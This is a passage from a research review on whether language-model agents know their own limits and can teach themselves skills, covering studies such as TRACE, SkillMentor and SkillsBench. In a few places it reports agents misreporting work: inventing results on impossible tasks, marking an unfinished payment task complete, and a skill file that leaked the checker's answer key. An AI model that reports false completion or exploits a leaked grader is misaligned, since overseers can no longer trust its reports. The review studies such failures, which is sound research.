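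For most models, ratings of effort or ability predicted failure better than ratings of confidence did. Using the best rating instead of confidence raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average. Effort worked best for tasks that needed reasoning, while confidence and ability worked better for recalling facts. Larger models gave lower effort ratings on the same tasks, which suggests the rating depends on the model as well as the task.

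The models gave these ratings after answering, too late to avoid a mistake, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also ran a test in which models could decline hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% of questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it got 32% of those it answered right, and 39% if the prompt told it to consider the required effort first. Gemini 3 Flash hardly improved under any instructions. Its ratings were informative, but it didn't decline the questions it rated as risky.

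So studies that measure only confidence probably underestimate how much a model's self-reports can reveal. But the gains from better questions are moderate, and there is no benefit if the model's answer doesn't affect what it does next.

### Inferring self-knowledge from behaviour

Models train on a lot of text in which people express doubt, so they can produce convincing expressions of doubt that have nothing to do with their own chances of success. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this problem by not asking models for estimates. Its approach is based on research on animals, which can't report their confidence but may skip a trial when they are unsure.

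In his Delegate Game, a model first takes a test of factual or scientific questions, which shows what it can answer. It then sees how well a simulated teammate did on other questions from the same collection. For each question in the game, the model can answer or pass it to the teammate, and the goal is to get as many right answers for the team as possible. If the model has some sense of its own uncertainty and uses it, it should tend to pass the teammate the questions it got wrong in the first test.

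A model could also do fairly well by passing on questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore measured how closely the decisions followed the model's own earlier results after statistically removing the influence of features such as topic, question length and, where available, human difficulty ratings. This partial correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. When he replaced the earlier results with a finer measure, how evenly a model spread its probabilities over the multiple-choice options, the correlation rose to nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models tended to do better. Most models thus seem to have an internal signal of uncertainty but make little use of it.

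Passing questions to a teammate rarely helped the team. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team ever scored higher than the better of its two players alone, by 5 percentage points on one question set and 9 on another. Some models hardly ever passed a question to their teammate, even when the teammate had a perfect record.

Ackerman acknowledges that he can't fully rule out clues in the wording of the questions. Developers may also have trained some models to know which kinds of question they are bad at. Ackerman expects people to sense more reliably whether they know a fact than whether they can solve a reasoning problem, but nobody has played the game with human subjects to check. He didn't find this difference in models. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) did include people, who succeeded at all its tasks, but these were about keeping track of what the players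 in a scenario know and believe.

Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline either. They cite a comparison by Trent Cash and colleagues, who used trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures and found that the models' estimates were typically at least as accurate as people's. People might judge long programming tasks better, but these studies give no reason to assume so.

### Can training improve self-assessment?

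Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six small models, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, to decide whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. To find out which problems a model could solve, they had it attempt each one five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right. For multiple-choice science questions, where guessing is easier, at least three attempts had to be right. They then used reinforcement learning to reward decisions that matched these results.

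Yang and colleagues scored the decisions with macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well a model identifies the problems it can solve and those it can't. Perfect decisions score 1, and a model that tries everything scores at most 0.5. Training raised the six models' scores from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89 in maths and from 0.42–0.55 to 0.57–0.69 in science. The models still solved problems about as well as before. They also tried fine-tuning the models directly on the correct decisions, but this left the models with only about a third of their maths performance and a fifth of their science performance on average. Training of that kind can make a model's self-knowledge out of date, because it changes the abilities the model learned to recognise.

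Yang and colleagues tested two of the models on subjects they had not been trained on. After training on science alone, the models scored 0.79 and 0.78 in maths, almost as high as after training on maths. Training on maths alone carried over less well to science, where they scored 0.63 and 0.51. The clearest test used 722 programming problems. Before training, the models attempted all of them and scored 0.36 and 0.41. Training on only maths or only science raised the scores to between 0.57 and 0.64. The trained models still attempted too many problems, 83–92% of them, although a single attempt succeeded on only 57–68%.

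Yang and colleagues tested whether the models had merely learned what is hard for any language model by comparing their programming decisions with the success rates of an unrelated model. The decisions followed the deciding model's own success rate (partial correlation 0.22 to 0.32) more closely than the other model's (0.04 to 0.09). Training therefore taught the models something about their own abilities, but the correlation is weak.

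In one experiment, Yang and colleagues used self-assessment to choose what a model should learn. From a pool of 50,000 medical multiple-choice questions, they selected those that a trained model would probably hand over, leaving out the most extreme cases. A model with 4 billion weights scored 42% on a medical test before fine-tuning and 48% after fine-tuning on the whole pool. Fine-tuning on the selected questions alone, between 5% and 20% of the pool, raised its score to 56–57%. For the model with 1.7 billion weights, the selection was hardly better than a random one. Picking the questions on which the model's predictions were furthest off worked badly for both models, much as people in the vocabulary experiments gained little from extra time on the hardest words.

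### Recognising a problem and acting on it

Most of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed. The newest model Ackerman tested dates from August 2025, and the newest ones tested by the Barkan, Kaddour and Bhattacharyya teams date from around the end of that year. Yang and colleagues tested only small models, so it is unclear how much the same training would help a large one.

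*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that two leading 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed a simple what-if question about their own behaviour on a school maths problem. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 as an agent on tasks they had deliberately made impossible or ambiguous, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed.

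In 64 such tasks on the command line, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 cases (84%) but handled it correctly in only 26 (41%). Correct handling meant formally abandoning the task, giving the right reason and not inventing a result. A test that measures only an agent's actions can therefore miss that the agent recognised the problem.

Chen and colleagues then had a program search for a harness that would make the agent stop when it should. The resulting harness raised the rate of correct handling from 45% to 94% on the same tasks that had guided the search. In a simulation of a shop's customer service, a harness found the same way did no better than the original on new impossible tasks, and the agent completed only 28% of the feasible ones, down from 59%. A second search that also rewarded completed tasks avoided this loss, but didn't reliably improve how the agent handled new obstacles.

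Chen and colleagues distinguish whether a task is feasible from whether a particular agent has the skill to do it. A task is infeasible if, for example, it depends on a missing record, because then no agent could complete it. GPT-5.5 judged feasibility well on command-line tasks, with an AUROC of 0.89, but reached only 0.63 on shop tasks. The command-line figure is far higher than any that Kaddour and colleagues found when models predicted success. The models and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a plausible reason for the gap is that an agent can check the available files for a missing record, while judging its own ability would require a history of its successes and failures, which it usually doesn't have.

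### Expecting to fail and lacking a skill

An agent can expect to fail a task even when it has the necessary skills, because the task may be unusually long or the instructions unclear. An agent that lacks a skill fails reliably, so the deficit shows up only across several tasks.

Suppose that 50 of the 120 failures in the opening example involve converting dates between calendars, while the other 70 have nothing in common. A model with an AUROC of 1 would rank all 120 below the tasks it can solve, but that wouldn't show that it had identified what the 50 have in common. Another model might correctly report that it is bad at converting dates but be unable to predict which conversions it will get wrong. The second model's report is more useful for self-teaching because it identifies a specific skill to practise.

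None of these studies asked models to name a skill they lacked. Ackerman came closest when he looked at which kinds of question the models handed over to their teammate. For nearly 30% of the question features that predicted these decisions, models tended to hand over questions they were comparatively good at. Several did so with questions that had numerical answers, for example.

The medical experiment suggests that a system sometimes doesn't need to name the skill, because well-chosen examples can serve as the description. But Yang and colleagues had already chosen the subject by supplying the pool of questions.

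Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept fewer contracts without learning which ones it would fail. Declining contracts prevents losses, but it can stop an agent from learning what it can do, since a model that declined a contract never found out whether it would have succeeded. To decide what to practice, the model would have to review its failed attempts and work out what they have in common.

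## Can a model work out from its failures which skill is missing?

An example in *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) shows why identifying a missing skill is harder than noticing a failure. A customer wants a refund to the credit card she paid with. The agent looks up the order, which lists the card, and her profile, which lists the card and a gift card. It then sends the refund to the gift card. The agent may have misread the records, or understood them and entered the wrong number. It may also have made a random slip, in which case it has nothing to learn.

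The model also has to name the missing skill at the right level of generality. "Refund this customer to her credit card" is too narrow, because learning it would fix only one task. "Be more accurate" is too broad to suggest any exercises. "Copy the right identifier from a record into a tool call" is more useful, because a program can generate thousands of varied exercises for it and check the answers.

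### Slips, faulty tools and missing skills

A single failed run can't show whether an error is random or systematic. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, warn that agents that write themselves a new rule after every failure end up with long, contradictory instructions, some of which address problems that never existed. They recommend looking for patterns across many runs.

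The harness can also be at fault. Shah and Kathrotia blame it when the model had the right idea, or solved the task on at least one retry, but a tool rejected its edit or the harness dropped an earlier instruction from the context. If the tools work and the model still gets the substance wrong on every retry, they conclude that the model has reached its limits and changing the harness would be wasted effort. This is only a rule of thumb, since a model that succeeds once in five tries may still need practice.

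### Finding the step that went wrong

Most tests of diagnosis measure only whether a model can find the step where a run went wrong, rather than which skill was missing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failed runs by teams of agents and looked for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The best automated method found the right step in only 14.2% of cases.

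Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the step in 51% of short logs, which average nine steps. In long logs, which average 29 steps, they found it in 25% and 36%, respectively. These figures are well above chance, but judging by the percentages, there were only 28 long logs, so one log changes a score by more than three points.

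Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the faulty step from the internal activity of small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the probe was right on 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right on at most 14%. The model may hold information about the error that it doesn't use in its answer. But the probe was trained on logs with the faulty step marked and the model wasn't, so the comparison probably overstates how much information the model held.

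Some of the low scores are due to unreliable labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the labelled failures and found the expert's label doubtful in 14. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. Several corrections could also fix the same failed run, so a failure may not have one true cause.

Ma and colleagues therefore treat a diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. Their system changes the instructions at the suspected step, reruns the task from there and checks whether the outcome improves. They tested 63 diagnoses of failures in the easiest tasks. The change worked in at least two of three reruns for 22 diagnoses, brought partial progress for 8 and made no real difference for 15. The other 18 tests were inconclusive. A test can be inconclusive because the agent cannot carry out the new instruction. In one task from a harder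 set, the agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a web page. The researchers noticed this gap themselves and added the tool.

A correct answer in these tests identifies where the failure occurred in one log. To work out which skill is missing, a learner also needs to know what many such failures have in common.

### How TRACE gets from failures to practice

TRACE first has an agent attempt many tasks in one setting, such as customer service. A language model that Kang and colleagues call the analysis agent then reads the attempts and lists the skills that the tasks seem to require. For each attempt, it decides which of these skills the task needed and whether the agent used each one.

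The system then compares failures with successes. For each skill *c*, it calculates

gap(*c*) = *L*(failed) − *L*(successful),

where *L* is the share of attempts lacking the skill among those that needed it. It keeps a skill if the gap is at least 20 percentage points and the skill is missing from at least 10% of all failed attempts.

Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks and solves 60. Checking the refund policy mattered in 50 of the failures and 40 of the successes. The agent neglected to check it in 30 of those 50 failures (60%) and 4 of those 40 successes (10%). TRACE would keep this skill because the gap is 50 percentage points and the skill is missing from 30% of all failures. If the agent forgot to greet the customer in half of the failures and half of the successes, the gap would be zero and TRACE would discard that skill.

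The comparison filters out habits that don't affect the result, but it can still pick out a habit that accompanies failure without causing it. Long tasks, for example, give an agent more chances to stop early and more chances to fail for other reasons. The labels can also be wrong. Kang and colleagues define a skill as something a task can't be solved without, so a successful attempt should never lack a skill it needed. If the analysis agent labels a successful attempt as missing a required skill, it is wrong about either the task or the attempt.

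For each skill that remains, another language model writes a practice environment, a program that generates exercises and scores them. The exercises use the same tools as the real tasks but invented customers and orders. People instructed this model to aim for exercises that the agent can already solve about 30–60% of the time, because reinforcement learning needs both good and bad attempts to compare. Human learners in the vocabulary experiments also gained most from medium-difficulty material.

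The agent then practises each skill separately. Its original weights stay fixed, and reinforcement learning changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights. For a model with about 30 billion weights, each adapter has 1.6 billion. Finally, TRACE trains a small switch that selects one adapter for each piece of text the model produces, so the agent can use several skills in one task.

### Does targeting explain the gains?

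Kang and colleagues tested TRACE on the 164 airline and shop tasks of τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service, and on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the share of tasks solved by Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Method | Source of improvement | τ²-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 32.9% | 26.0% |
| ADP | Fine-tuning on public records of other agents' work | 32.3% | 30.2% |
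| AWM | General tool-use exercises | 38.4% | – |
| Direct training | Reinforcement learning on customer-service tasks | 37.8% | – |
| SWE-RL | Reinforcement learning for programming | – | 32.6% |
| GEPA | TRACE's skill descriptions, refined and added to the prompt | 39.6% | 31.0% |
| TRACE, one skill | One adapter | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| TRACE, all skills | Several adapters and a switch | 48.2% | 41.0% |

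A newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, improved from 50.0% to 59.1% in customer service and from 68.0% to 73.2% in programming. The best competing methods reached 53.7% and 70.4%. The older model's customer-service gain held up when Kang and colleagues repeated the test three times with some randomness in the model's answers.

These results show that the whole method works, but they are weaker evidence that the diagnosis does. On τ²-Bench, the agent solved only about three more tasks with the best single adapter than it did after general tool-use exercises. The programming result, a lead of 20 tasks over SWE-RL, supports targeting more strongly. But TRACE's exercises also copied the benchmark's tools, so the agent may have benefited from getting used to them.

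The way TRACE combines skills matters at least as much. When Kang and colleagues trained a single adapter on the exercises for all four customer-service skills, the agent solved 40.9% of the tasks. The full system used the same diagnoses and exercises but switched between separate adapters, and it solved 48.2%. That difference is nearly half of the full system's total gain of 15.3 points.

GEPA received the same diagnoses as text and did worse, which suggests that knowing the name of a skill helps less than practising it. To isolate the value of the diagnosis, Kang and colleagues would have needed to run all of TRACE on skills that the analysis had rejected, with the same number of exercises, which they didn't do.

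It is also unclear how far the gains extend. For programming, TRACE made its diagnoses on tasks separate from those in the test. Kang and colleagues mention no such separation for customer service, so the analysis agent may have seen attempts at the tasks later used in the test. On ToolSandBox, a different test of tool use, the customer-service agent completed 20 of 129 scenarios perfectly, up from 19 before training. Its average score for partial progress rose more clearly, from 0.41 to 0.48.

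### How SkillMentor learns to look for weaknesses

TRACE uses failures that occur in a given set of tasks, whereas *SkillMentor* (Bao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to provoke them. An executor, whose weights never change, does the tasks. A second model, the Mentor, learns to find the executor's blind spots, which are recurring failures that written instructions can fix.

The Mentor first tries out the available apps for ten steps, then proposes eight tasks. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the executor both attempt each task and receive scores between 0 and 1. The Mentor's reward for a task is

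reward = max(0, score of the stronger model − score of the executor).

If the stronger model scores 0.9 and the executor 0.2, the Mentor's reward is 0.7. If both score 0.9 or both score 0.1, the reward is zero. Reinforcement learning therefore trains the Mentor to propose tasks that are possible but that the executor can't yet do.

The Mentor next takes the task with the largest difference, if that difference is large enough, and reads the executor's failed attempt. Its instructions are to identify the single most important mistake and write a skill file that prevents it. It can also update an existing file or merge two. It produces eight candidates, and the executor retries the task with each one. A candidate enters the collection only if it raises the score by more than 0.5, and the Mentor's second reward depends mainly on the size of this improvement. The system later deletes files that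 hardly ever lead to success when the executor uses them.

Bao and colleagues tested three small executors on AppWorld, where agents do chores in simulated apps, and BFCLv3, which tests whether models call functions correctly. The skill files raised the results by about 10 points on AppWorld and 17–20 points on BFCLv3. For the executor with 4 billion weights, they also varied how the Mentor worked:

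| Mentor | AppWorld score of the executor |
|---|---|
| No Mentor and no skill files | 24.4% |
| Trained without the reward for exposing weaknesses | 29.2% |
| Same model without any training | 29.5% |
| Trained without the reward for useful skill files | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash without special training | 33.5% |
| Trained with both rewards | 35.1% |

This is better evidence for targeting than TRACE offers, because the setups being compared differ in fewer ways. Training the Mentor without the reward for exposing weaknesses worked no better than leaving it untrained. With that reward, a Mentor with 4 billion weights did slightly better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is about 70 times larger. But even without that reward, the Mentor explored the apps before proposing tasks, so the practice wasn't random. The result therefore shows that learning which tasks to propose helps, but it doesn't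 measure the full difference between targeted and untargeted practice.

### One failure in both systems

In one AppWorld task, the executor had to accept a payment request for a carpool on Venmo, a payment app. It searched the list of past transactions, found nothing to accept and marked the task complete. With one of the Mentor's skill files in its context, it instead used the function that lists pending payment requests. It found the request, saw that the balance was too low, added $10 and approved the payment.

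To create such a file, the Mentor has to propose a similar task that the stronger model can do and the executor can't, then identify from the log that the executor looked in the wrong list. The remedy is quick and easy to read, but narrow. A file about Venmo requests may not help the executor find a pending invitation in a calendar.

TRACE would analyze the Venmo attempt alongside all the others. Its analysis agent might label the missing skill as telling pending items from completed ones. If that skill was missing in at least 10% of failures and much less often in successes, TRACE would generate accounts containing both kinds of item and reward the agent for acting on the right one. The resulting adapter might also help in other apps. If the skill was missing in fewer than 10% of failures, TRACE would not train it.

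TRACE names broader skills than SkillMentor does. Its four customer-service skills were reasoning about structured data, making precise tool calls, completing several steps, and checking conditions before acting, and these can overlap. The refund to the gift card counts as an imprecise tool call in the paper, but an analyst could just as well call it a failure to compare two records. SkillMentor's files avoid this ambiguity because they describe particular procedures, and the system needed 42 of them for the executor with 4 billion weights.

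### What people and other models supplied

Neither system began looking for weaknesses on its own initiative. People designed each stage and left some of the decisions to models.

| | TRACE | SkillMentor |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to look for gaps | Built into the procedure | Built into the prompts and rewards |
| Environment | A benchmark chosen by the researchers; models write the practice programs | Simulated apps and functions chosen by the researchers |
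| Choice of skill | Analysis agent, within limits set by people | Mentor, within limits set by people |
| Verifier | The benchmark's own scoring for diagnosis; generated programs for practice | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Who analyses the failures | An unnamed language model | A separately trained model |

A strong model that diagnoses a weak one is closer to a teacher than to a learner, so it matters which model does the analysis. An earlier method, *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025), explicitly uses a teacher model to infer which skills a student model lacks from its wrong answers. Kang and colleagues call TRACE self-improvement but don't say which model their analysis agent uses, so their results don't show that the model being trained could have diagnosed itself.

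SkillMentor comes closer. In one setup, the Mentor and the executor started as copies of the same model. Even before training, the Mentor's skill files raised the AppWorld score from 24.4% to 29.5%, so a small model can extract something useful from its own failures. But the setup relied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash to show that a task was possible and to judge the attempts. The judge compares each attempt with a reference solution that its prompt presents as correct, so an error in that solution could make a good attempt look like a blind spot.

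### Were the diagnoses correct?

A higher score doesn't prove that a diagnosis was right. In another of the AppWorld examples, the executor had to find a recipe in a notes app and text its name to someone. In their summary, Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to creating a new note instead of searching for the existing one, and the name of the skill file that fixed the task matches that diagnosis. But their record of the attempt shows that the executor extracted a password incorrectly and then tried to log in to the phone with an email address instead of a number. The skill file also contained the correct login procedure, which probably explains why it helped.

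Kang and colleagues ran TRACE's analysis ten separate times to check whether it found the same missing skills. Three of the four customer-service skills came up every time, and the fourth came up eight times. The list is therefore unlikely to be a product of chance, but it could still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same misreading ten times and no person checked the labels.

In SkillMentor, Bao and colleagues gave executors skill files that the Mentor had written for other models. If the files addressed one model's particular weaknesses, they should have helped that model most. But the executor with 9 billion weights did about as well with other models' files as with its own. It scored 41.0% on AppWorld with its own files and between 40.3% and 41.6% with files written for seven other models, so its gains seem to come from general advice about the apps that almost any agent could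 use. The smallest executor, with 0.6 billion weights, did benefit most from its own files. It scored 13.6% without files, 24.3% with its own and at most 22.5% with any other model's, so the Mentor's diagnosis did capture something about that model itself.

Researchers have devised more direct checks. *EvalTree* (2025) compares diagnosed weaknesses with weaknesses known in advance, and measures how many of the known ones were found and how many others were wrongly added. *RoboFoundry* (2026), a system for agents that control robots, tests a correction on other tasks that depend on the same ability. The same test for TRACE would check whether an adapter trained for precise tool calls mainly helps with new tasks that the model fails for lack of precision, or helps about equally with everything.

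## Can an agent write tools, instructions or code that give it the skill?

TRACE acts on its diagnoses by training extra weights, which requires chips and access to the model. An agent without these can still write a program or instructions, save them and use them on later tasks, much as SkillMentor's executors used files that another model had written.

A task from *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how much skill files help agents, shows what such a file can do. The agent has to work out from US river-flow records which measuring stations are at risk of flooding. Without a file, agents typically set a simple threshold or fitted the wrong statistical curve, and they succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. With a file that named the standard method and listed the exact function calls, they succeeded in 68.5%. In this case, people supplied the file. An agent that wanted to supply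 its own would have to:

1. write a function or instructions that work for a whole class of tasks,
2. test them on cases where it can tell whether the result is right,
3. store them with a note on when to use them, and
4. retrieve them when a later task matches that note.

A function is easier to test than instructions because a computer can run it on known inputs, while an agent has to follow instructions before anyone can tell whether they help. Even when a file is good, an agent may not retrieve it correctly. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) gave agents suitable files for 84 SkillsBench tasks. Success rates fell substantially as the researchers first let the agents decide whether to load the files and then added irrelevant ones from a collection of 34,000.

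### Voyager's library of small programs

Voyager, the Minecraft agent from 2023, was one of the first systems built on a language model to go through all four steps by itself. Guanzhi Wang and colleagues gave it the aim of discovering as many different things as possible. GPT-4 proposed one task at a time, based on the agent's inventory, its surroundings, and its earlier successes and failures. If the agent had a wooden pickaxe, for example, GPT-4 might propose mining stone.

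GPT-4 wrote a short function for the task and the game ran it. GPT-4 then received any error messages, the new state of the game, and a verdict from another copy of GPT-4 on whether the task was complete. If the function still didn't work after four rounds, the agent moved on to another task. If it worked, the agent saved it with a description. For each new task, the agent retrieved the five saved functions whose descriptions best matched the task, and new functions could call old ones.

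Wang and colleagues then removed one part at a time. The agent found 93% fewer kinds of item when it got its tasks in random order, and 73% fewer without the verdicts. Without the library, its progress levelled off in the later stages. The agent also used its saved functions in a new world, starting with an empty inventory, to complete four tasks it hadn't seen before, such as making a diamond pickaxe.

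Voyager worked under favourable conditions. People had written the basic functions for moving, mining and crafting. GPT-4's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft, and the inventory shows at once whether the agent has made something. The method also needed a model that could already program well. The agent found 5.7 times as many kinds of item when GPT-4 wrote the code as when the weaker GPT-3.5 did.

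*Toolformer* (2023) fine-tuned a model to call existing tools, such as a calculator, wherever the result made the following text easier to predict. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), a strong model wrote and tested functions that a cheaper model then used.

### Skill files that agents write in advance

Minecraft is a single, well-documented game, whereas SkillsBench covers professional work in areas such as healthcare, finance, manufacturing and software. Each task has human-written instructions, an isolated computer environment, a reference solution and a program that checks the result, so no model acts as judge. Li and colleagues tested agents with no skill files, with human-curated files, and with files the agents had written themselves.

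The first version, from February 2026, used 84 tasks and seven combinations of model and harness. Curated files raised the average success rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. A later version used 87 tasks and 18 combinations, and the average rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. The researchers tested self-written files on only some of the combinations:

| Model | Version | No files | Self-written files | Curated files |
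|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | First | 11.0% | 11.0% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | First | 17.3% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | First | 22.0% | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First | 30.6% | 32.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | First | 30.6% | 25.0% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Later | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Later | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Later | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |

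In the first version, writing their own instructions made almost no difference to the agents on average (−1.3 points). In the later version, all three agents did clearly worse when they wrote their own instructions, although Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher effort setting with its own files than with none.

The large gain from curated files is partly due to how Li and colleagues chose the tasks and files. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance, and the researchers took their skill files from the best quarter of those they had rated. The choice of tasks also put self-written files at a disadvantage, because a model can only write down what it knows or can find out, and the reviewers favoured tasks for which that was not enough. In the first version, curated files lowered the success rate on 16 of the 84 tasks, sometimes because they steered an agent away from a simpler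 approach that would have worked.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, takes the first results as a sign that models can't yet reliably write the procedures they would benefit from. It also calls for independent replication on other benchmarks.

### Why the self-written files failed

SkillsBench has a serious weakness as a test of self-teaching, because the agents wrote their files before they had tried the task. In the later version, one agent wrote the files and a fresh one did the task. The first agent's prompt included "Do not solve the task directly." That agent could look around the environment, but it had no score or failed attempts to learn from. A person writing a manual for a job she had never done might also produce vague advice and confident mistakes.

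In the first version, agents often recognised that a task needed specialist knowledge but wrote only general advice in their files. For example, they named a software library without explaining which of its functions to use. In other cases, especially in manufacturing and finance, they did not recognise that they needed specialist knowledge.

For the later version, Li and colleagues examined a small number of attempts, mostly ones with extreme results, and found problems that had little to do with how well the skill files were written. In 10 of 12 attempts by the GPT and Gemini agents, they never opened or mentioned the files. In a task about converting a 3D model, Claude produced a correct result while preparing its skill file, left the result in a temporary folder as instructed, and was still writing the skill file when the attempt ended.

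When agents did use their files, they could repeat errors in them. One file for calculating the mass of a scanned object contained a firm warning that the measurements were in millimetres. The agent converted the units without question, and its answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000. But the task may have been ambiguous, because its maintainers later changed the checking program to accept answers based on millimetres too.

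The best result for a self-written file came from a leak. The agent had written the file inside the test environment, and the file listed the exact components and labels that the checking program would look for. Because it was an answer key for that one task, it would not have helped the agent with the next task.

The later scores therefore reflect ignored files and interrupted work as well as bad advice. This is less of a problem for the first version, because the agent wrote its instructions at the start of the same attempt and was very unlikely to overlook them. Those instructions had an average effect of about zero, which suggests that a model gains little from writing down what it already knows. The experiment can't show what a model would write after practice.

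Other researchers have since used SkillsBench to test methods that revise skill files, including SkillRevise and CoEvoSkills. But *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the benchmark has changed. Only 79 of its 87 tasks are among the 86 used for SkillRevise, and some of those 79 have new instructions or files, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

### Reading good work and trying to match it

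*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether practice helps an agent write screenplays without any change to its weights. The system first reduces professional scripts for short online dramas to outlines, removing the dialogue, gestures and pacing. An agent then tries to write each full episode from its outline. A second agent compares the attempt with the original and describes the differences, and a third turns these into rules on cards that the writing agent can look up next time.

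The researchers also had an agent derive rules by reading the same 20 scripts without trying to reproduce them, and gave it the same number of updates. They then tested both sets of rules on 385 episodes of six dramas not used in the learning. The table shows the six measures for which they considered either higher or lower values better.

| Measure | No rules | Rules from reading | Rules from attempts | Human scripts |
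|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that stop mid-action | 34% | 32% | 67% | 62% |
| Episodes that open with a conflict | 52% | 52% | 74% | 59% |
| Episodes that put key props to use | 46% | 48% | 58% | 57% |
| Conflicts per 1,000 words | 2.10 | 1.81 | 3.69 | 3.47 |
| Lines per episode that no camera could show | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Dramatic "stimulus" words per episode | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

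The agent that only read professional scripts produced 131 cards and hardly improved, while the agent that made its own attempts produced 23 cards and improved on all six measures. Li, Yin and colleagues explain that professional scripts contain no beginner's mistakes, so an agent that only reads them doesn't find out what it does wrong. This supports the objection to SkillsBench, because both agents had the same material and only one tested itself against it.

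The agent had excellent feedback, since each original script served as a model answer. The measures count features and don't establish that the scripts are good. The agent may also have overdone a rule, because it opened with a conflict far more often than the human writers did. Early in the project, the cards filled up with details of particular stories, and one card reached 2,500 lines. The researchers then capped the cards' length, which forced the system to write more general rules.

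### Skills from experience without an answer key

An agent at work usually has no correct answer to check its work against. *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent can learn without one. The agent carries out a series of tasks on simulated websites, such as changing an address in an online shop. It sees how the websites respond, and a language model judges each finished task, but the agent is never told whether it actually succeeded.

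If the judge rates the task as solved, the system cuts the record of the task into short overlapping pieces. A model picks out those that could be reused, such as opening the settings page, and turns each into a small program with a description. To test a program, the system reruns the original task with the program in place of the steps it came from, and keeps it only if the judge still rates the task as solved. In later tasks, the system gives the agent five programs at every step, chosen to fit both the goal and the current page.

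With SkillAny, GPT-4.1's average success rate rose from 28.1% to 37.6%, and its steps per task fell from 6.0 to 4.8. A small Qwen model's success rate rose from 16.5% to 24.2%. With both models, AWM, an older method that saves workflows from earlier tasks, did slightly worse than using no skills, so experience alone doesn't guarantee useful skills. SkillAny tests its programs before saving them, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that testing made the difference.

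*From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using no outside feedback. Its system, Ctx2Skill, gives a model a long technical document, such as the rules of an unfamiliar system, and produces a skill file for working with it. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes exercises and marking criteria. A second, the Reasoner, attempts the exercises, and a third judges the answers. If the Reasoner fails, other copies work out what it misunderstood and add to its skill file. If it succeeds, they revise the Challenger's instructions to make the next exercises harder.

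This competition can get out of hand. The exercises may become so extreme that the Reasoner's file fills up with advice on odd cases. The system therefore saves the file after every round and also collects some easy and some hard exercises. At the end, it tests all the saved files on both collections and chooses the one with the highest value of

(*h* + 1)/(*H* + 1) · (*e* + 1)/(*E* + 1),

where *h* is the number of hard exercises solved out of *H*, and *e* the number of easy ones solved out of *E*. Suppose each collection contains five exercises. A late file that solves four hard and two easy ones gets 5/6 · 3/6 ≈ 0.42. An earlier file that solves three hard and four easy ones gets 4/6 · 5/6 ≈ 0.56, so the system chooses the earlier one.

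On CL-bench, a test of how well models use new information from a document, GPT-4.1 solved 11.1% of the tasks without the files and 16.5% with them. The files raised GPT-5.1's score by 4.7 points, to 25.8%, and GPT-5.2's by 3.2 points, to 21.4%. These gains are modest, and the models still fail about three quarters of the tasks or more, but the improvement required no human teacher or answer key. The document probably helped, because the judge could only catch an error if the Challenger had understood the document well enough to write good criteria. If all the copies share a misunderstanding, none of them can correct it, which is why the need for an outside verifier also arises when models train on their own data.

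All these methods let the agent attempt something before writing a skill, and all did better than the same model without skills. This is good evidence that models can write useful skills for themselves. The size of the improvement seems to depend on the feedback, but the tasks and measures differ too much to rank the methods.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

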